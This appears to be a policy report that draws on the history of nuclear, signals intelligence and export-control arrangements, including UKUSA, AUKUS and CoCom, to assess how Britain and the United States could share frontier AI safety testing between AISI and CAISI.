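British and American staff also had close ties during the war, but these did not stop Congress from ending the arrangement or persuade Truman to preserve it. They helped more in rebuilding it. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos and later ran Britain's weapons programme, kept meeting his old American colleagues. When the law changed, people like him knew what each side could offer.

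Secrecy hurt the first arrangement. The present one seems to benefit because legislators know about it and few voters think about it. The UK Parliament's *Amendment, done at Washington on 25 July 2024, to the Agreement* (2024) records that ministers laid the latest amendment before the Commons the day after it was signed. A Lords committee reported on it that October, and it took effect a month later with little public argument.

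The clearest difference between the two periods is in American law. In the second, a statute already made such sharing lawful, so a new president did not have to find an old note or guess what it meant. Statutes are also slow to change, which kept Britain out for twelve years after 1946 but now protects the exchange, because a hostile Congress would have to pass a new law to forbid it.

However, the law only permits sharing, and American interest decides how much is shared. *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (Stewart, 2024) transcribes a note in which British defence staff told a minister how secure American help was. When Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1971, the United States withdrew support on everything except basic technology, even though the 1958 agreement remained in force. The exchange recovered after Britain resumed testing, and Britain helped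 persuade Washington to share the nuclear side of its Trident missile system by completing a warhead called Chevaline on its own.

The pattern was similar in 1946, when cooperation on uranium continued but cooperation on reactors did not. Technical gain therefore seems to explain the depth of the sharing better than the law does, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The same British note says the United States had never depended significantly on Britain, and that no single British contribution could have served as a bargaining counter. Where the gain is modest, it probably helps that continuing is lawful and routine, while stopping would need a decision.

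One agreement between two countries is not enough evidence to separate these causes cleanly. The Cold War also began in earnest soon after the break, and having a shared enemy may have mattered as much as any of them. The defence staff thought the agreement's legal terms were the best Britain could have obtained, but saw no guarantee that Washington would keep to them if it judged that its own interests were suffering.

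### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also harder to detect and changes quickly and unpredictably, and private companies develop much of it. Hatz accepts many of these differences but argues that the comparison can still provide useful concepts, help identify policies that would fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

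For sharing between allies, the most important difference between nuclear technology and frontier AI is who owns it. After 1946 the American government owned the fissionable material and controlled the secrets, so once Congress and the president had agreed to share them, hardly anyone else had to consent. Frontier models belong to companies, so a copy of the 1958 agreement would cover what CAISI knows about a model but not the model itself.

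Article III is a closer precedent. Westinghouse, a private manufacturer, supplied the submarine propulsion plant, and the American government promised only to "authorize" the sale. In an AI agreement, Washington could similarly promise to let willing developers give their models to AISI. That promise would have applied directly to the interruptions of 2026, when American officials stood between the companies and the institute. But Westinghouse had a stronger motive to cooperate than an AI developer would, since Britain was paying.

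The pace of AI is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the governments have seldom needed to change the treaty to change the work done under it. Formal changes have been slow. Twelve years passed between the 1946 Act and the Mutual Defence Agreement, and even the uncontroversial amendment of 2024 took almost four months to enter into force. But according to Stewart's document, the governments also added annexes that were not contractual commitments, and the United States had honoured them in full. A short law could similarly authorise CAISI to share certain kinds of finding with named allies, and leave the choice of models to working groups.

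Secrecy protected a lead in nuclear weapons for longer than it does in AI. A country that stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium and the plants to make it, whereas openly available AI models catch up with the leading ones within months. Even so, one work in Hatz's review finds that Soviet spies took key ideas from the wartime bomb project despite its strict security. Another argues that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs, which fits what happened to the Hyde Park note.

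The nuclear rules on use and publication would also work badly for AI safety findings. Under the Mutual Defence Agreement, Britain may use what it receives only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest. Since 2024, any publication that draws on shared information has been subject to both governments' review processes. If AISI worked under such rules, it could learn from CAISI that a model helps people make a biological weapon and still be unable to warn Australia or British hospitals without American permission. An AI agreement would need to let each side publish conclusions after a short delay unless the other gave a reason not to, while still requiring permission to publish technical details.

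Britain's record shows how wanting access to an ally's secrets can distort safety reporting. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, was then trying to persuade Washington to share its nuclear secrets again. He played down the danger and kept the full official report from the public because he feared the truth would turn Congress against the deal. An institute that depends on American goodwill for access to models could face the same temptation when it finds an embarrassing flaw in one of them.

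The entry test of 1958 would be a bad one to copy in an AI agreement. Congress rewarded an ally for having built nuclear weapons by itself, which gave Britain another reason to test a hydrogen bomb. Sharing AI findings only with countries that had trained their own frontier models would likewise push allies into the race that safety cooperation is meant to make less dangerous. Skill in testing AI models would be a better qualification, and Britain already has it. But the cuts of 1963 to 1971 suggest that Britain would have to keep demonstrating that skill after signing the agreement.

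## How signals intelligence sharing has worked since the 1940s

Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications, since the Second World War. Their code-breakers and military officers arranged this without a vote in Parliament or Congress, and the texts of the agreements stayed secret until 2010. With Canada, Australia and New Zealand, they form the Five Eyes partnership, named after a marking on documents that only those five countries may read. Unlike the nuclear exchange, this sharing continued after the war. Governments now plan to send sensitive reports on AI through the same channels.

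### From a wartime bargain to the 1946 agreement

Historians usually call the first agreement BRUSA. Edward Travis of the Government Code and Cypher School, Britain's code-breaking centre at Bletchley Park, signed it in 1943 with Major General George Strong, the head of US Army intelligence. The two sides promised to exchange "completely" what they learned from the signals of Axis armies, air forces and secret services (War Department, 1943). The United States took main responsibility for Japanese military codes, and Britain for German and Italian ones.

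American liaison officers could see every decoded message, and an American team went to Britain to work on German machine ciphers. Strong told his superiors that the arrangement would meet the army's immediate needs and give Americans the experience to become independent in the field.

Everyone who received the most secret material, known as Ultra, had to follow the same British rules. Commanders could not attack a particular ship or land target revealed by Ultra unless air or land reconnaissance had also taken place, because the enemy might otherwise work out that the Allies were reading its messages.

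American officials began preparing for peacetime soon after Japan's surrender. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945) approved a draft agreement with Britain on 1 November. The two countries were also discussing atomic energy, but those talks broke down the following April.

Colonel Patrick Marr-Johnson signed the signals intelligence agreement for the London Signal Intelligence Board on 5 March 1946, and Lieutenant General Hoyt Vandenberg signed for an American board of State Department, army and navy officials. The agreement, later renamed UKUSA, is still the foundation of the partnership, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* and related material.

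The officials who negotiated the agreement also ran the work it covered. Less than three weeks before the signing, the State-Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1946) was planning to discuss the FBI's request for translations with FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. Officials like these knew what they wanted from the other side and could start delivering their own part without new laws.

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed five months later, did not restrict this exchange. When Congress legislated on signals intelligence in 1950, it made unauthorised disclosure a crime but let the president and designated agency heads decide who was authorised, so agencies could keep sharing with allies. Secrecy had made the wartime nuclear promises vulnerable to a conflicting statute, but the signals agreement faced no such statute.

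### Full exchange unless somebody objects

In October 1956, GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, and the American National Security Agency (NSA) informally agreed a revision of the 1946 agreement. They kept changes to a minimum, so the revised text, in LSIB's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), gives a good picture of how the original worked.

The two sides agreed to exchange everything from raw intercepts to translated messages, with different exceptions for products and methods. An agency could leave out a product, such as a set of decoded messages, only if the other side agreed. It could withhold a code-breaking method without the other side's agreement when its "special interests" required it, but it had to tell the other side and describe the method well enough to convey its significance. Both sides promised to keep exceptions to "the absolute minimum".

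In an early version of the rules, each agency promised to supply its intelligence to the other "without request and as a matter of routine", as Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reported. Sharing could therefore continue without an official approving each exchange. Under the nuclear agreement of 1958, by contrast, the sending government must first decide that each exchange will promote its security without unreasonable risk, so inaction by an official holds up the exchange.

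AISI and CAISI could adopt the signals intelligence rule for dangerous capability findings. Each would send its findings automatically and tell the other when it left something out. Because a partner would then know that something was missing, it would be harder to cheat in secret, which is the kind of cheating that weakens trade links. An institute could still withhold a finding without saying so, and the other might not find out.

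The main agreement had only 13 short paragraphs. Appendices covered security, communications, liaison and relations with other countries, and the agencies revised them often. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of 1946 and 1948 Appendices* compares two versions made only two years apart. In LSIB's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), the British and American boards let the directors of the NSA and GCHQ change seven appendices themselves, provided they respected the spirit of existing policy.

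The 1956 negotiators went further and left technical matters to the directors, who would continue to settle them through letters and signals. They warned against trying to "over-formalise" these arrangements. AI testers would need similar freedom to change their tests and risk thresholds.

Shared security rules gave each side some confidence that its secrets would be safe abroad. British and American officials drew up the rules before the 1946 signing and based both countries' own regulations on them. Each side needed the other's consent before giving the material to anyone who would exploit it commercially. AI institutes would have to adapt that rule, since the company that built a dangerous model is usually the one that can fix it. They could allow warnings to the developer but still forbid the sale of test results to its competitors.

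Each country kept a senior liaison officer in the other, who normally had unrestricted access to the areas where staff produced the intelligence. The agencies could also place specialists in each other's units, and they maintained secure communications links used only for this work. The AI institutes have often promised staff exchanges but have published little evidence of a comparable permanent presence.

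Either country could end the whole agreement at any time, with no minimum notice period. On paper, this gave Britain less protection than the default 180-day notice period in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Washington suspended after three months. The exit clause therefore cannot explain why the signals agreement has lasted for 80 years. Joint circuits, shared targets and staff who depended on one another probably did more to discourage either country from leaving.

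### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

Britain and the United States did not treat the other three countries as equal founders. In an early draft released by NSA (1945), the negotiators defined the British Empire to exclude the Dominions, the self-governing countries that included Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They later gave the other Commonwealth countries an intermediate status, as neither parties to UKUSA nor "third parties", the term for everyone outside the United States and the Commonwealth.

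Canada moved first, with a request in September 1946. Its representative then told the American board, later called USCIB, that Canada wanted to be free to ask American centres for intelligence, according to the board's minutes. He thought Canada could supply its own communications intelligence without a formal agreement. The Americans had to obtain Britain's views before completing any arrangement with Canada, and they needed Britain's approval for a direct arrangement with Australia or New Zealand.

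The NSA says the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, although Britain was already working with Australia and New Zealand by then. New Zealanders worked alongside British and Australian staff at a joint centre in Melbourne under GCHQ's technical control. Canada, Australia and New Zealand all had to accept the common security rules. USCIB's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) records that an American committee approved new terms for these countries in May 1955, after agencies commented on the draft.

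| Country or group | What it received under the rules of the mid-1950s |
|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | All raw intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material, apart from agreed or notified exceptions |
| Canada | Technical material relevant to its agencies' tasks; other material with the consent of the country that produced it |
| Australia and New Zealand | Raw, technical and finished material on agreed tasks, though either side could withhold items in special circumstances |
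| Third parties | Only what Britain and the United States both approved |

The third-party rule affected what members could do as well as what outsiders received. Britain and the United States each had to seek the other's consent before working with an outside country on communications intelligence, and then share the results. Neither could tell outsiders that the agreement existed. They still made arrangements with outsiders, and in the 1950s American officials proposed a formal third-party agreement with a partner whose name the NSA still withholds.

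The ranking survived the Cold War. The NSA calls the other four members "Second Parties". Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013 that listed about 30 third parties, including Germany, France, Japan and South Korea. Those countries negotiate for what they receive, with no general promise of full exchange.

Membership in UKUSA does not fully protect a country from surveillance by its partners. Newsday described the agreement as partly a deal not to spy on one another, but a leaked NSA draft directive on it (2005) sets out policies under which either country could, on its own, collect the communications of the other's citizens. A member of an AI exchange should likewise expect its partners to keep looking for information it has not chosen to share.

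### New Zealand's quarrel with Washington

The partnership's hardest test began in 1984, when New Zealand elected a Labour government that refused to admit nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny whether a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so in early 1985 New Zealand turned down a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan because it could not be sure the ship carried none.

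The United States cancelled military exercises with New Zealand and sharply reduced the intelligence it shared with the country. In August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, their defence treaty with Australia. New Zealand wrote its anti-nuclear policy into law the following year.

The public quarrel damaged the signals partnership but did not end it. New Zealand kept working with Britain, Canada and Australia. Australia could share its own intelligence but could not pass on American material without permission. Nicky Hager, a New Zealand journalist who interviewed intelligence staff for a 1996 book, found that the signals agencies had kept cooperating much more than the quarrel suggested. In 1989 New Zealand opened a new interception station at Waihopai, which contributed to the partnership.

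It is still hard to say exactly how much intelligence sharing stopped, because the exchange was secret and both governments had reasons to influence how it was described. Washington wanted other allies to see that defiance had consequences, while New Zealand's leaders wanted to show that the country could manage. According to a leaked American cable, intelligence ties were fully restored in August 2009, more than 24 years after New Zealand refused the Buchanan.

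New Zealand offered its partners a useful location and staff who already knew the system. The United States would have lost some coverage of the South Pacific by expelling it completely. Washington still reduced the supply of finished reports to New Zealand, which needed them more than the United States needed New Zealand's. A small ally in an AI partnership could similarly stay in technical working groups but lose access to the reports it wanted most.

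### Leaks, lawsuits and selective withholding

From June 2013, newspapers published details leaked by Snowden of mass surveillance by the NSA and GCHQ, including their exchange of data. Voters and courts could now question arrangements that officials had kept secret for decades. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in February 2015 that the rules for receiving certain American data had been unlawful until the government disclosed more about them during the case. The judges did not stop the exchange, because they thought those disclosures had fixed the problem.

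None of the five countries left. Canada imposed a narrower pause in 2014, when its signals agency stopped sharing some metadata, such as records of who had contacted whom, after finding that it was not properly hiding information that could identify Canadians. The agency continued to cooperate on other subjects while it tried to fix the fault.

More recent disagreements have followed a similar course. In July 2025 the American director of national intelligence reportedly ordered officials not to share information about Russia-Ukraine peace talks with the other four Five Eyes members. That November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence on suspected drug boats because it feared involvement in unlawful American attacks. The American secretary of state disputed the story. If these accounts are right, members can refuse to share intelligence on one subject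 while continuing to share on others.

This flexibility helps the partnership last, but it also makes how long it lasts a poor measure of what a partner receives. Britain, for example, could remain in the Five Eyes for another 80 years without learning what CAISI had found in a particular model.

### The American pause in Ukraine

Ukraine had no comparable place in the partnership when the United States paused intelligence sharing with it in March 2025. American officials confirmed the pause on 5 March, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued publicly at the White House. On 11 March they announced that sharing would resume, after Ukraine said it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire.

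Accounts differed on how much intelligence the United States had stopped sharing with Ukraine. Washington also reportedly told Britain not to pass American material to Ukraine. An ally that receives American intelligence therefore may not be able to share it with a country the United States has cut off.

Trump's officials were able to use the pause to press Ukraine into negotiations because Ukraine depended heavily on American warnings and targeting information. The United States also learned a good deal from Ukraine, but it could manage without that for a week. Cutting off GCHQ would disrupt American collection as well as British, because GCHQ and the NSA have divided work and exchanged raw material for decades.

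This comparison does not prove that a long-standing agreement protects its members from a determined president. Ukraine was at war and in negotiations, which gave Washington an unusually strong reason to apply pressure. New Zealand also lost American intelligence for political reasons, despite its membership, but it had other partners and continuing technical work to rely on. No other country could quickly replace what the United States gave Ukraine.

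British access to frontier models looks more like Ukraine's position than GCHQ's. AISI provides useful test results, but an American developer can release a model without them. Britain's access would be more secure if American agencies relied on AISI for tests they could not easily repeat, such as difficult cyberattack simulations or specialised examinations of a model's safeguards.

### AI work in the partnership

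The Five Eyes countries' cooperation on AI is most visible in public advice on cybersecurity. In April 2024 the NSA and cyber agencies from all five countries published voluntary guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others. The agencies recommended testing models before use, restricting access to them and keeping model weights in isolated, well-protected storage.

In June 2026 Britain and Canada, through the Five Eyes cybersecurity partnership, joined a call for organisations to act on rapidly changing cyber risks from AI, according to their joint statement of October 2026, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026). The call was also public advice, and did not commit governments to give one another access to models or test results.

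The October statement, which renewed the two countries' AI partnership, goes further by including "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", the part of the partnership closest to UKUSA.

AISI is not an intelligence agency, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Canada's cyber centre is also part of its signals intelligence agency. If AISI discovered that a model could break into a type of power-station software, British officials could use existing secure links and shared classification rules to warn cleared Canadian colleagues within hours.

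But UKUSA's promise of full exchange would not automatically apply to AI findings. The agreement covers intelligence from foreign communications, and a laboratory test of an American company's model is not an intercept. The negotiators also excluded the United States and the Commonwealth from their definition of a foreign country. Britain and Canada would be using UKUSA's channels and security practices, but they would need a separate commitment to send AI findings routinely.

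A secure link to Ottawa would not override AISI's contracts with developers either. If a report contained classified American findings, Canada might need American permission to see it. Officials could prepare for this by writing standard versions of a report for different partners.

### What secret channels leave out

Intelligence channels work well for details that an attacker could use, such as the steps a model took to enter a network, but badly for standards that companies must read and outside researchers need to criticise. The agencies have recognised this by publishing their AI security advice. In November 2023, Britain and the United States sought wider support for guidelines on building AI securely by enlisting agencies from 18 countries, including Japan, South Korea, France and Germany.

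Japan, South Korea, France and Germany would have trouble getting the secret findings because none of them is in the Five Eyes. The first three belong to the international network of AI institutes, and Germany takes part through the European Union, but Britain could still need permission before sending Tokyo or Paris a warning that contained American intelligence. Waiting for permission could matter a great deal if a company in one of the four countries was already running the model.

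Agencies could reduce the delay by preparing two reports, one with the full technical evidence for cleared staff and another telling a wider group what to do. There is a precedent in the wartime Ultra rules, which required commanders to turn secret intelligence into ordinary orders that did not reveal its source. A hospital can likewise install a software fix without knowing how a model found the flaw. But an independent scientist could not check the finding from the second report alone, and a foreign government might hesitate to restrict a model on evidence it could not see.

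Secrecy also limits what elected representatives can learn about intelligence sharing. The National Archives opened its copy of the *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946) only on 25 June 2010, so most of the politicians who funded the work never could read the text. The British Parliament and US Congress now have intelligence committees, but partners' secrecy rules can still limit what these committees learn. Under Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013, a minister can withhold sensitive information from the Intelligence and Security Committee, including material from a foreign government that has not agreed to its disclosure.

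When Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model in 2026, AISI's director was able to confirm this in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee. If Britain had arranged its access through classified channels, he might not have been free to answer. Ministers could avoid this restriction by keeping technical findings secret while publishing which models AISI has tested, which partners have received the results and when access stopped.

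## Defence technology pacts and allied export controls

Companies and laboratories that send defence technology abroad usually need an export licence, even when the recipient is a close ally. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, removes many of these licence requirements among its members. CoCom, a Cold War committee of Western governments, coordinated which exports to refuse to the Soviet bloc. An ally might want an AI agreement to include both easier access to American models and shared export controls that keep those models from hostile states.

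### The AI work in AUKUS

The leaders of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first pillar is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under the second, the three countries jointly develop other military technology, including AI and autonomy, quantum technology, cyber capabilities and hypersonic missiles.

In an April 2023 trial in England, the three armed forces used drones and ground vehicles together to find and track military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. A trial in Australia later that year tested how robotic vehicles coped with electronic attack. That December, defence ministers announced plans to run common algorithms on maritime patrol aircraft to process data from floating sensors that listen for submarines.

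These projects show that allied governments can share trained models and test them together for weaknesses. But the governments controlled the models, which had narrow military tasks. Testers checked whether a drone could recognise a tank, which is much simpler than checking whether a general-purpose model could help somebody make a weapon. The public record of the AI work also covers mostly trials, with little evidence of equipment in regular service.

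In June 2025 the Pentagon began a review of AUKUS under Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, who had questioned whether the US Navy could spare submarines for Australia. The Pentagon did not publish the review, which finished in December, but said it had found ways to strengthen the partnership, which President Trump wanted to go "full steam ahead". The dispute was about submarines, but US withdrawal could have ended the AI work too, just as a trade dispute suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal's paragraph on safety institutes.

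### How the licence exemption works

The State Department licenses arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons on the US Munitions List and related software, designs and technical help. In December 2023 Congress told the department to exempt trade with Australia and Britain once their export controls met certain standards. Both countries changed their rules to qualify, according to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*.

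The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024. In the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), its main conditions are:

- The transfer must be to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Each party must be a US government body, an American company registered with the department, or an "authorised user", meaning a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted.
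- The value must stay below the level at which the department has to notify Congress.
- The item must not appear on the Excluded Technology List.

The excluded list covers most missile technology, cluster munitions, the F-22 fighter and much classified electronic warfare equipment. Classified items not on the list can move without a licence, though both sides must still follow their own security rules. The department first proposed excluding certain source code too, but dropped this after companies commented on the draft.

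By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users, according to the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The department estimated that about 18% of licence requests for the two countries still concerned excluded items. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. Congress set limits of 30 days for requests linked to agreements between governments and 45 days for others, with some exceptions.

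The final version of the rule, published on 30 December 2025, made British and Australian government departments eligible without requiring them to be on the list of authorised users. It also added an exemption for equipment that supports the three countries' forces abroad. DLA Piper (2026) points out that it did not shorten the list of excluded technologies. Washington had suspended its technology deal with Britain earlier the same month, so the trade dispute evidently did not spread to arms licences. However, American arms makers gain from easier exports, and the department presented the rule as part of Trump's drive to speed up foreign defence sales. A safety exemption would have less support from industry.

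Congress had tried something similar during the Cold War, when it directed the president to certify CoCom members whose export controls met set standards. Most exports to certified members would then need no licence. By 1991 no president had certified any member, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The AUKUS law worked better, probably in part because Congress gave the State Department short deadlines.

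### Whether AI models and tests fall within the exemption

The exemption would do little for AISI's access to frontier models. It lifts only ITAR licence requirements, while the Commerce Department controls exports of commercial products that can have military uses, such as general-purpose models. The department introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, under President Biden, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Commerce also issued the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

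| What an ally wants to receive | Would the AUKUS exemption help? |
|---|---|
| Weights of a general-purpose model | No, because any licence would come from the Commerce Department |
| Weights of a model built specially for a weapon | Probably, unless the weapon or its software is on the excluded list |
| A model the State Department newly adds to the arms list as an unclassified type of weapon | Probably not, unless the department says so |
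| Published evaluation software, such as AISI's Inspect | It generally needs no licence |
| Tests built specially for a military system | Probably, with the same limits as the system itself |

In the third row, "unclassified" means that the item fits no existing category. Such items go in the arms list's final category, XXI, and are ineligible for the exemption unless the department specifically says otherwise. If Washington decided that a frontier model was itself a weapon and put it in Category XXI, AUKUS would not give Britain automatic access to it.

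AISI belongs to a national government department, so it could already use the exemption for a military model. But the exemption would not require the American company to send the model, and Britain would need American permission to pass it on to a country outside AUKUS. Companies asked the State Department to ease transfers to NATO and Five Eyes partners as well, and it refused.

The Commerce Department could write a similar exemption for AI testing. It could vet allied institutes once, publish a short list of models that they may not receive under the exemption, and promise quick decisions on those. The decisions would have to come within days, because a wait of 16.6 days would use up more than half of the 30-day testing period that the White House has asked developers to allow before release. Congress would have to put the exemption into law to stop a later commerce secretary from cancelling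 it. Even then, an official could still privately ask a company to hold a model back, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026.

### How CoCom kept a common barrier

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the three Benelux countries as members. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953. The members signed no treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that they had ever put their understanding in writing.

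They kept three lists, for weapons, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most arguments were about the industrial list, which included computers and other civilian products with military uses. Members agreed not to sell some goods on this list to Communist countries at all, limited the quantity of others, and only monitored and reported sales of the rest. They revised the lists every few years. One estimate puts the number of embargoed items at 86 in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 in 1976.

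A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government for an exception. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests, and any member could veto one. In practice they refused few. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. American companies also made about two fifths of the requests that year, mainly because they led the world in computers.

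American officials were slow to answer other countries' requests, and Europeans suspected them of protecting American sales. The Office of Technology Assessment often met this suspicion in Europe but did not establish that it was true. An AI committee would be open to the same charge. If the United States blocked the sale of a French model to a third country on safety grounds, French officials would wonder whether the aim was to win the customer for OpenAI.

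CoCom could not punish anyone. Each member enforced the rules through its own export laws, customs officers and courts. A government could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale the others opposed, but this happened only about 12 times in the first 30 years. More often, governments left awkward cases off the agenda. CoCom also relied on exporters to report themselves, which a declassified CIA paper described as perhaps its greatest limitation.

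### The machines that went to Leningrad

The best-known breach began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the Soviet Union with milling machines and the computers that guided them (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). The machines could cut metal along nine axes at once, which made them suitable for shaping quiet submarine propellers. On their licence applications, the companies said the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japanese inspectors did not question this.

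Japanese officials said the sale came to light because the Moscow manager of a trading firm involved in it threatened to reveal it unless he was paid. Nobody paid him, and he reportedly wrote to CoCom in December 1985. The Pentagon said it had pieced the story together from several clues. Either way, CoCom's own procedures had not detected the sale for more than four years.

After the affair became public in 1987, Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and proposed a tougher export law. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for export control violations from three years to five and promised to double its licensing staff. The chairman and the president of Toshiba, the parent company, resigned. In 1988 Congress imposed a three-year ban on imports from the two companies directly responsible and barred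 their parent companies from most American government contracts for the same period.

American officials said it would cost $25 billion to $30 billion to regain the advantage in tracking submarines. That figure is doubtful, because Japan disputed the damage and the Soviet Union was also making its submarines quieter on its own.

CoCom had no penalties of its own, but Washington could punish a foreign company by restricting its access to the American market. The scandal also led two members to improve laws that the committee had no power to change. Copied model weights would be harder to police than milling machines. Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, whereas a thief can copy a model in hours and run it without the seller's help.

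### Why CoCom lasted, and what replaced it

At first, CoCom depended on American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid, so the threat to withdraw aid cannot explain why CoCom lasted another four decades.

The members' shared wish to keep weapons from the Soviet Union explains more of it, and the easy exceptions limited what the controls cost their exporters. The committee also gave Japan a list to cite when China or the Soviet Union asked for sensitive goods, and some West German officials thought the Japanese would be less careful without it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union, at least for a time.

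Informality also helped CoCom. German officials thought a formal version would collapse, because France would refuse to acknowledge it publicly and parliaments would have to debate the embargo. Secrecy had left the wartime nuclear promises without protection against a new American law, but it did less harm to CoCom because members carried out its decisions under export laws their parliaments had already passed.

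CoCom could not make members agree where their interests differed. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It expected Britain to reject the proposal in CoCom, so it took it to NATO instead. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored NATO's decision. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

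CoCom's members lost their common enemy when the Soviet Union collapsed. At talks in July 1993, Washington wanted a new body that kept the veto, while Britain and Germany wanted to close CoCom without replacing it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*. That November, the 17 members decided to end CoCom and work on a new arrangement, and CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account.

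The Wassenaar Arrangement, which governments agreed in December 1995, is much looser. Its 42 members share control lists and exchange information about sales, but none can veto another's exports, according to an Arms Control Association fact sheet. The members also do not name a common target, and Russia is one of them.

Without a veto, members' licensing decisions can diverge. *Wassenaar Failure*, an article in the trade magazine *American Machinist*, claimed that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of its companies' applications to sell machine tools to Chinese customers, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The magazine's readers were losing those sales, so its figures warrant some caution, but members were free to decide differently.

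Wassenaar members still need consensus to change the control lists, so Russia can block additions. In September 2024 the United States therefore introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside Wassenaar. It waived many of the new licence requirements for countries that had adopted matching controls. This approach combines AUKUS's easier trade between allies with CoCom's restrictions on others, and it needs no treaty or standing committee. Allies could control model weights in the same way, perhaps through a group such as Pax Silica, if each had a law covering them.

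Wassenaar also shows how shared export controls can hinder safety work. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", aimed at companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. Security researchers protested that the wording could also cover the methods they used to find and report flaws, and in 2017 members added exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Researchers who test whether an AI model can break into networks produce similar material. Any joint control on dangerous models would need an exception for testing institutes from the start, because AI develops too quickly to wait four years for a correction.

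### The defence AI partnerships of 2026

Britain added two defence agreements on AI in 2026. On 24 August, Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a declaration in Kyiv. According to Army Technology, the declaration gives British researchers access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian store of battlefield data from thousands of cameras and sensors. The Jerusalem Post reported that the first pilot projects include fibre-optic sensors to protect military sites and low-power AI chips for drones.

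The declaration, reproduced in 10 Downing Street's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, mentions assurance twice. The governments plan "joint assurance" alongside models they develop together, and universities are to research AI assurance. In defence, the word usually means evidence that a system works as intended and stays within its limits, which is a safety concern for a drone that chooses targets. But the governments set no tests, standards or deadlines, and do not mention frontier models or dangerous capabilities.

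The partnership with the United States is even vaguer. Burnham was due to announce it at the United Nations on 22 September, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Britain's Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's chief AI office would work together to speed up "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The announcement described no testing, though "trusted" could imply it, and neither government appears to have published a text. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked two AI companies to withhold new models from AISI, so closer cooperation on military AI evidently did not protect the civilian institute's access.

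The Ukrainian declaration is also an example of nesting, in which governments place a small agreement under a larger one. It creates no legal obligations, but it refers to the two countries' security agreement and the 100-Year Partnership they signed in January 2025. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* calls the AI deal a key part of that partnership.

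Placing the declaration within the 100-Year Partnership gives officials established contacts and a reason to keep meeting, though it does not make the declaration binding. A later government that dropped the AI work would have to explain why it was abandoning part of a century-long commitment. The declaration is also safer than the Technology Prosperity Deal in one respect. The governments did not make its operation depend on progress under the larger agreement, so a dispute over another part of the partnership would not automatically suspend it.

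However, the larger agreement also shapes the purpose of the smaller one. Ukraine is fighting for survival, so its joint work with Britain will favour systems it can use soon, and senior defence officials will lead that work. If Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on frontier models under AUKUS, defence ministries would probably run it too. They have secure buildings and far larger budgets than the AI institutes, but they would have little reason to study a commercial chatbot unless ministers wrote a defined role for AISI and CAISI into the memorandum.

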